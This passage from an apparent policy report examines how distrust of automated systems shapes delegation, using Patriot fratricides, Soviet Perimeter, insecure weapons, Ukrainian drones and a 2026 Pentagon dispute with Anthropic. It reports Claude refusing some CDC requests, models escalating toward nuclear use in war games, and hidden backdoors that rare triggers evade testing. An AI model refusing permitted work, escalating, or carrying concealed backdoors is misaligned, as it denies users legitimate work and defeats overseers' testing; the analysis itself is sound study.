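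A company can reverse some decisions to adopt an AI model more easily than others. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. If someone discovered a backdoor in that model, DoorDash could remove its permissions long before it could replace it, provided the larger system could still work without those permissions.

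Companies that use both Chinese and American models could help show how much doubt affects delegation. Suppose one lets an American model issue refunds on its own but requires approval for a Chinese model that is equally capable and equally hard to hijack. The difference would be a fair measure of how much autonomy the company withholds because it distrusts the developer, which download counts cannot measure.

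## Automated weapons before large language models

Armed forces let machines choose and attack targets decades before any company had AI agents, so they have a longer record of the results. That record bears on the earlier disagreement between Michael Horowitz, who argues that commanders reject unreliable weapons because lives depend on them, and Paul Scharre, who points out that commanders tolerate many accidents.

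Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several American systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions, including the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile system. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that armed forces have seldom used the automated modes of such air defences in conflict. That restraint supports Horowitz's view, but there are exceptions, of which Patriot is the best documented.

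### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot's radar detects an aircraft or missile, and its computer classifies the object by its flight path and other features. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Commanders in that situation would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot works in lower, more crowded skies, where it can more easily mistake one object for another. Early studies that Hawley worked on supported the view that the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous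 situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. At this stage, doubt limited delegation, as Horowitz would expect.

The Gulf War of 1991 changed this. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic. Experts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot hit. There were reports of near misses involving friendly aircraft, but no accident, and the Army came home confident. Hawley warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect. The Army then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. In a 2003 briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had become worse at tracking aircraft because they had concentrated on ballistic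 missiles for 12 years.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected. Developers did not fully fix the problem. The findings never reached the training courses, and crews learned to trust the system "without question".

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery detected a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), engineers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and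 the criteria were so broad that a descending aircraft met them.

Two checks should have identified the Tornado as friendly, but both failed. Its identification equipment did not answer the battery's encrypted query, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery crew fired on the Tornado, killing both airmen.

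Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, Hawley's 2007 report says under ten seconds, and FlightGlobal, drawing on a US Central Command report, says less than a minute. FlightGlobal's account adds that the operators were newly trained and watching up to 50 tracks. A minute might have been long enough to ask the neighbouring battery. Even a short delay could have helped, because the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

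In the British account, the crew launched the missile, so people made the final decision. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the machine, which made their approval a weak check.

Commanders now wanted a second look before anything fired. They left the system in automatic mode but added a safeguard by having batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then pick a target but not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. A battalion-level officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

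After the second accident the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more in that campaign. Doubt had ended almost all delegation within days, but this did little harm because no more Iraqi missiles came. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone could get the Air Force's permission to fire. Commanders would have faced a much harder choice if Iraq had kept firing.

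### A rare error in a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and certainly or probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

Two mistaken shots in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. By the rule of thumb given earlier, testers would need more than 60,000 sorties without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was lower. Yet those two shots were 18 percent of the 11 shots American crews took. If almost everything a machine detects is harmless, it can make mistakes very rarely and still be wrong in a large share of the cases in which it acts.

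Slides from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course, published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), give two reasons why crews kept using the automatic mode despite a problem with the radar. The first is that crews had little time, since an Iraqi missile could arrive three to seven minutes after launch. The second is that missing a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten.

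Suppose that failing to shoot down a missile would kill 1,000 people and firing at something else by mistake would kill two. Firing then saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds 0.2 percent. So a crew could seriously doubt its computer and still be right to let it fire.

The computer, however, classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which threatens a radar and its crew rather than a city. If a missile hit would kill four soldiers and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, the crew should fire only if the chance that the target is a missile exceeds 33 percent. The Army had good reasons to automate defense against ballistic missiles, but its crews brought the same habits of speed and trust to decisions about anti-radiation missiles, where doubt should have counted for far more.

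### What changed after 2003

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the identification equipment, since many exercises had already shown that it performed poorly. An Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal a system for crews with such limited training.

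The Army responded by adding oversight to the chain of command, teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, and accepting that the system could be wrong. It also tested a new coordination centre that would move the firing decision from two people in a van to a larger team at battalion headquarters. The test used software meant to correct the faults of 2003, but Hawley's team found that friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software nevertheless contained little about them.

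By 2017 the automatic mode remained, the Air Force still held the authority to fire, and training times still fell short of what Hawley thought necessary. The accidents had therefore changed who could authorise a shot, and to some extent how crews learned to supervise, more than what the machine could do. Hawley does not think the Army should have removed the automatic mode, because operators who insisted on checking every shot would be overwhelmed in an attack by many missiles at once.

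Patriot, often cited as a warning about automation, is poor evidence that armed forces override their doubts. The crews had hardly any doubts, because the Army had trained them not to question the system. The people who did doubt it, such as Hawley and some of the testers, did not control how crews used it. Once three deaths had made commanders doubt it too, restrictions followed quickly.

### Perimeter and the fear of a first strike

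Soviet planners had a different reason to automate. They feared that a surprise American attack would kill the leadership or cut its communications before it could order a response. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes interviews in which virtually all the former Soviet officials said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike.

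The interviews themselves appear in a Pentagon-funded study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Soviet missile forces' control systems, said satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact. Officers did not treat it as confirmed until radar picked up the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. An order from Moscow then took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that well-informed leaders did not trust Soviet forces to survive an attack and respond effectively. That left them with a choice between striking first and launching on a warning that might be false.

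Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, gave leaders another option when they received an ambiguous warning. The journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) explains that they could switch it on and wait, knowing that somebody or something would retaliate if the attack proved real. If an attack destroyed the command centres, special rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the surviving missiles.

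Suppose the leaders think a warning is 90 percent likely to be false. Without Perimeter, they must either launch, with a 90 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, or wait, with a 10 percent chance of losing the power to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, they can wait without losing that power. In this case automation was meant to make the leaders less hasty, by delegating a decision that would arise only if they were dead or cut off.

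#### Why the Soviets apparently kept a person in the system

Surikov told his interviewer that he and his staff had designed a trigger that would automatically launch the command rockets when sensors detected the light, shaking and radiation of a nuclear attack. The director of his institute and the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and according to Surikov the trigger "was never realized". Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had explored such systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable.

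Korobushin contradicted this. In 1992 he told Hines and colleagues that a system then in place would launch all remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button. When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, he replied that it was normally switched off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis. Several other officials agreed with him. It is odd that the man who supposedly put an end to the automatic trigger later described it as working, and the interviews do not establish who was right.

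In other accounts, people made the final decision. In the early 1980s Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, visited the deep concrete bunkers where a few duty officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). When Thompson asked what he would have done in their place, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

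That uncertainty may have been worth keeping. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that, during a crisis, Perimeter's sensors wrongly report an attack while the links to Moscow are down. If the duty officer would launch half the time, the chance of an accidental war falls to 1 in 2,000. The officer would also fail to retaliate against half of all real attacks, but few governments would strike first knowing they had a 50 percent chance of being destroyed in return. The Soviet Union could therefore keep a human check without losing much deterrence. But a secret system could not deter anyone, and Yarynich later called keeping Perimeter hidden "utter stupidity".

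Soviet experience with other machines gave officers good reason for doubt. In 1983 a warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve many more and did not report an attack. Scharre also described VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s meant to estimate the likelihood of a surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks. The KGB rewarded its agents for sending reports, so the agents filled the system with worthless data.

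#### Distrust of people

Distrust of people was part of the reason for Perimeter. Gizmodo's *Russia's Doomsday Machine* describes one of its purposes as restraining Soviet hotheads who might want to strike first. In Thompson's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, Yarynich praises the system because "we remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military."

The United States faced the same danger and relied more on its officers. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair (1993), American commanders traditionally had advance authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This required less machinery than Perimeter but meant trusting more people with the power to launch. A government choosing between the two arrangements therefore had to weigh its doubts about a machine against its doubts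 about its own officers, and the more it doubted its officers, the more reason it had to choose the Soviet one.

### Whether leaders would delegate nuclear launch today

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments are unlikely ever to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Nobody has data from a real nuclear war to train such a system on, and an enemy might manipulate the information it receives. American law calls for a human in the loop, and in late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

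The article mainly argues that presidents and party chairmen would not surrender the most important decision of their lives, because they are confident in their own judgement. This is plausible, but it does not show that doubt about AI holds them back. A leader who trusted a model completely might still refuse to give up the power to launch.

The argument also doesn't cover a system like Perimeter, which acts only after the leader is dead and so takes no power away from the leader. The leader may even see it as a way of making sure an order will be carried out. According to Surikov, a senior party official had approved an automatic trigger before the military rejected it. So technical doubt among officers may protect against such a system better than politicians' self-regard does.

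The fear that made Perimeter attractive could grow. According to the same article, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a warning and choose a response, but new manoeuvring missiles could leave them less than ten. A country that doubted it could still retaliate, the case that worries Horowitz, might give AI control over detecting attacks but require a person to give the order. If that person has three minutes and no other source of information, this may differ less than it appears from letting AI give the order.

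### Weapons that their owners know to be insecure

People can also distrust a weapon because someone else might take control of it. In October 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. The GAO reported that Pentagon testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team broke into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

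Officials in charge of the weapons told the GAO they believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed test results as unrealistic. One programme had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. The testers had deliberately used fairly simple methods, so a capable enemy could probably have done more. These findings are harder to reconcile with Horowitz's view than the Patriot accidents are, because the Pentagon's own testers had shown the flaws before anyone had to rely on the weapons in a major war.

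Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist, offers an explanation in *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019). Digital technology makes armed forces more effective, so they come to depend on it, and their dependence gives an enemy more to gain by attacking that technology. Suppose an army has a strength of 60 with old equipment and 100 with networked equipment, but only 40 if an enemy disables the network. The army is stronger on average with the network as long as the chance of losing it is below two-thirds. It can therefore adopt the networked equipment even if it thinks the network has an even chance of failing in war.

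Schneider argues that such choices make war more likely. An enemy who attacks the network first can remove 60 points of strength at once. The army knows this, so in a crisis it has a reason to use its networked weapons before it loses them. Doubt about whether a weapon will survive can then lead the army to use it sooner, even though the same doubt was a reason not to buy it.

This comes closer than most examples to doubt causing haste, but the haste is in deciding to attack. Commanders could rush to use a vulnerable weapon while keeping every shot under human control. They would delegate more only if automation were the fastest way to use the weapon.

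### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, pilots fly small attack drones by watching video from the drone and sending commands by radio. The enemy can jam these signals and cut off the pilot's control during an attack, often in the last stretch before the target, where the defences are strongest. A drone that can recognise and follow the target by itself can still finish the attack.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. With that advantage, a drone doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth using. Suppose jamming leaves a remotely piloted drone with a 10 percent chance of hitting its target, while an autonomous one hits the target 50 percent of the time, hits nothing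 45 percent of the time and hits the wrong thing 5 percent of the time. Hitting one target would take ten piloted drones on average, but only two autonomous ones.

The autonomous drones would also hit one wrong object for every ten targets they destroyed. Such a mistake might do no harm over an empty field but could be unacceptable near a village or the army's own trenches. A commander who doubts the software can limit where it may take over.

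Armies can also limit how much of the attack they hand over. If the pilot selects a vehicle and the drone only steers itself through the last few hundred metres, a person has still approved the target. A drone that searches an area and chooses what to attack has much more autonomy. Front-line drones had faced years of jamming by October 2025, but Scharre said then that they were still remotely controlled "for the most part". He expects armed forces to move towards swarms of cooperating autonomous drones, but over several decades.

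Pilots in both armies also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio. The cable limits a drone's range and can snag or break, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact. Its popularity suggests that many units wanted a reliable connection more than an autonomous drone. Jamming has created demand for autonomy, but doubt about the software is one reason, along with cost and habit, to prefer the cable.

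Competition explains the use of autonomy better here than it did for Patriot. Each side jams the other's drones and looks for ways to defeat the jamming, so the pressure comes from losses at the front and not merely from a belief that rivals are in an arms race. But a unit that fully trusted the software would have even more reason to use it. Jamming makes deployers accept more doubt about the software. This supports the claim that competition overrides doubt, which is weaker than the claim that doubt speeds the handover of autonomy.

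### Which mistake the user fears more

| | Patriot in 2003 | Perimeter | Insecure weapons | Jammed drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Seconds to about a minute | Minutes, after a warning | Little before a war, severe in a crisis | Seconds after the link fails |
| Cost of acting wrongly | A few friendly lives | Nuclear war | Varies with the weapon | From a wasted drone to civilian deaths |
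| Cost of failing to act | Up to thousands of lives | Loss of the power to retaliate | A weaker force | A missed target |
| Reversibility | Crews can abort a missile in flight, if they notice in time | None after launch | Engineers can fix flaws, but slowly | None once the pilot loses contact |
| Human alternative | Good against aircraft, poor against ballistic missiles | Duty officers, or commanders with advance authority | Older equipment with fewer connections | Fibre-optic control |
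| Response to doubt | New procedures and tighter authority to fire | Apparently a human decision at the end | Little correction by some programmes | Mostly remote control, with autonomy for part of the attack |

High stakes alone did not make armed forces cautious. They favoured automation for Patriot because failing to stop a ballistic missile could be hundreds of times worse than a mistaken shot, but they favoured a human decision for Perimeter because a mistaken launch would have been the worst possible outcome. The same amount of doubt can therefore hold back the automation of one weapon and hardly affect that of another, depending on whether users are more afraid that the weapon will act wrongly or fail to act in time.

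Time pressure made automation attractive in all four cases, but it mattered less where people could still do the job. A Patriot crew could have handled aircraft in semi-automatic mode, as the Army had originally intended. Ukrainian pilots who control a drone through a cable do not need it to operate autonomously.

Such alternatives can disappear through neglect. By 2003 Patriot officers had spent 12 years learning to counter ballistic missiles, and they were no longer good at identifying friendly aircraft themselves. The Army could order them back to manual control in a day, but restoring the skill would take much longer. When an armed force begins to doubt a machine, it may therefore also have good reason not to rely on the people who would replace it.

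## The Pentagon in 2026 and the exclusion of Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon decided it could not trust one of its AI suppliers and removed that company's models from its systems. In the same year it ordered its staff to adopt AI faster. Because the Pentagon acted on both distrust and haste, its conduct helps separate the effects of distrust from those of haste.

### Caution before 2026

The armed forces were wary of large language models at first. The Space Force paused its use of generative AI in September 2023. The Navy's chief information officer found that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations, according to Axios' *AI hits trust hurdles with U.S. military* (2024). Jacquelyn Schneider, who had studied how armies come to depend on vulnerable networks, and the AI researcher Max Lamparth tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta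 in simulated war games. The models tended to escalate, and even suggested using nuclear weapons.

Doubt was probably slowing delegation, but it was not the only cause of delay. Each service owned its data, and lawyers had to approve sharing it. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, told Axios that the armed forces adopt the newest technology only when a war forces them to experiment or when a few officers refuse to give up on it. The caution was uneven. The Pentagon was considering uses from office work, where mistakes matter little, to combat. American defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude in 2024.

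### A strategy that put speed first

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sent senior leaders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define alignment. He may have meant the alignment of models with their developers' aims, or agreement among the Pentagon's offices. If he was writing about models, he was openly stating the view that competition overrides doubt. He treated imperfect alignment as a drawback that the Pentagon should accept, so he was not claiming that doubt is itself a reason to hurry.

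Hegseth then ordered that the latest models be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" that met monthly could waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed problems with testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would have their funding reviewed. One of seven priority projects would develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Another would give three million staff access to leading models through a portal called GenAI.mil.

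The board might have power over the policy that gives senior leaders a formal role in decisions about certain autonomous weapons, if that policy rests only on the Pentagon's own rules. Hegseth did not mention the policy, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy.

The 30-day target also limits how much testers can learn. Suppose they can run 100 realistic exercises a day. After 20 days without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.15 percent. To be as confident that it is below 0.015 percent, they would need 200 days without a failure, but if a new model replaces the old one every two months, each model will be replaced before they can finish.

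Hegseth was willing to accept models that might not work as intended, but he took other doubts about AI more seriously. He told the Pentagon not to use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that made their answers less truthful, or models whose makers restricted lawful military uses. He gave it 180 days to start including a clause allowing "any lawful use" in every new contract for AI services.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

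Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but permitted many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security risk in the two years they had been in place. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

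In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He worried about rights as well as reliability in surveillance, because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

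The restriction on weapons thus came from doubt. The company that had trained and tested the model wanted its customer to delegate less to it.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from defence work on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, refused on 26 February.

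The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He made the formal designation on 3 March, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Between those two dates Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

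### Whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude

In a four-page memo giving the government's reasons, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He said the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

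He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

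Anthropic replied that it gives the Pentagon a finished version of Claude, which it then can't access, alter, shut down or monitor. It said that to change how Claude behaves, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. In the San Francisco case, the government offered no evidence against this and stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

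The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could hide a change in a future version. Judge Rita Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of task it plans to use it for, and that nobody had shown these tests to be inadequate. Her answer is stronger legally than technically, because even a million clean tests are almost no evidence against a backdoor with a rare trigger. But this is true of every supplier's models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether Anthropic was less trustworthy than other suppliers.

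The Pentagon's hurry to install new versions increases the risk of a hidden change. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that a supplier hides something harmful in any new version. An armed force that installs a new version every two months would have about a 0.6 percent chance of receiving at least one bad version in a year, compared with 0.1 percent if it used one version all year.

### Two laws and two rulings

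Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation. Lin's court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled first, followed by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
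| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Does motive matter? | Yes; stating limits openly is not sabotage | Not according to the majority |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also struck down the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

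In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the exclusion followed Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract terms. He accepted that the company had good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude to avoid certain tasks, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely. Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

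He had some evidence that Claude might refuse an order. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the court's finding that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin described a case from 2025 in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model and it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggested that the agency was dissatisfied. A refusal like this is inconvenient in an office and could get people killed in combat. But it is much easier to find in testing than a backdoor, because the model refuses whenever someone asks for the forbidden thing.

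Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reported that she noted the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not mean it to apply to a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

The courts did not contradict each other on what counts as a supply chain risk, because the two laws define it differently. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. But the courts disagreed about the Constitution. The majority rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its speech, and held that the Pentagon could exclude the company before hearing its objections because it needed to move quickly. The Washington court had already refused in April to suspend the designation, partly because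 the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling conflicted with Lin's and gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

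### What replaced Claude

Claude stayed in service while the Pentagon looked for replacements. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that officials announced the addition of Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil on 31 August, a day before the 180 days ran out. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that officials at that point expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, partly by speeding up the switch to leading models adapted for military use.

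The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). It missed its deadline for doing so by about five weeks because so many systems contained Claude. One was the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by Palantir, in which Claude sorted and analysed information. Meanwhile, the Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI, and military staff used OpenAI's tools more.

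Some civilian work did stop for a time. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models. A contractor for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the San Francisco designation and the wider bans, but this did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

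It is not publicly known whether the change reduced AI's autonomy in any military task. Claude may not have had much autonomy to lose, since sorting intelligence for an analyst is closer to advice than to delegation. If Claude's replacement is allowed to do the same things in Maven without approval as Claude was, the Pentagon changed its supplier without delegating less. If the replacement started with fewer permissions, distrust of Anthropic slowed delegation, at least until officers came to trust the new model.

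### Distrust or control

On one reading, the government blocked a capable model because it distrusted the supplier, much as people who expect doubt to slow delegation would predict. The government told Lin that it could not trust Anthropic "to ensure the integrity of its models". At the Washington hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

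The Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk yet wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which Anthropic called a contradiction. This is weaker evidence against real distrust than it seems, because officials can distrust Claude and still have reason to keep using it for a while. Suppose they put the chance of sabotage at 1 percent in any six months, and sabotage would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from six more months of Claude is then 10 units. If removing it overnight would disrupt operations and do 50 units of harm, officials should wait until a replacement is ready.

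They should still replace it eventually if they can find a safer supplier. But like Crypto AG's customers, they gain nothing by switching to one they have just as much reason to doubt.

Other facts are harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would be strange if he thought sabotage was likely. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Perhaps officials distrusted the company but needed the model too much to refuse it, in which case its usefulness outweighed their doubts. A buyer worried mainly about hidden biases would also have had reason to hesitate over Grok, because an earlier version had looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions.

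The government's account of its motives also shifted. Hegseth's ultimatum implied that it would be enough for Anthropic to agree to the "any lawful use" clause. In San Francisco, the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, so agreeing to the clause would not have removed the risk.

In the other reading, the dispute was over who controls the use of a model. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The Washington majority likewise found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

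This second reading fits the sequence of events better, because the Pentagon had praised and cleared Anthropic for two years under the same restrictions and designated it only after it refused to drop them. The two readings overlap, since a commander who fears that Claude will refuse an order doubts whether it will do what its user intends. But that doubt is about limits Anthropic has announced, not a secret loyalty.

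If control was the main issue, distrust of Anthropic may have removed a limit on delegation. Anthropic banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, and Hegseth's strategy requires that Claude's replacements have no such ban. The clause permits such uses but does not require them, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used the new models that way. Suppliers may also add safeguards. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly included a "safety layer", though Amodei, whose company had just lost the work, dismissed it as "safety theater".

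The payment company could make a similar choice. Suppose its supplier warns that the agent isn't reliable enough to issue refunds alone, and forbids this in the contract. The company resents being told how to run its business and moves to a supplier that sets no conditions. It switched because it distrusted its supplier, but it can now let an agent issue refunds alone, and that agent may be no more reliable than the old one.

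Other suppliers will also have noticed what Anthropic's caution cost it. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by between 50 and 100 percent. Henderson warned that whoever replaced it would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A supplier in that position has a reason to keep quiet about what its model does badly, so the Pentagon might have fewer doubts about its models only because it knows less about them.

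## How organisations act on ambiguous warnings

Hegseth and Amodei each made a deliberate choice about how far to trust Claude. Most doubts about an AI model come from less clear signs, such as an odd test result, a small accident or an engineer's unease, and somebody has to decide whether to stop work because of them. People who study organisations have found that managers often don't decide by comparing the chance of harm with the expected gain, although the formal models of races assume that deployers do.

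### Targets and survival

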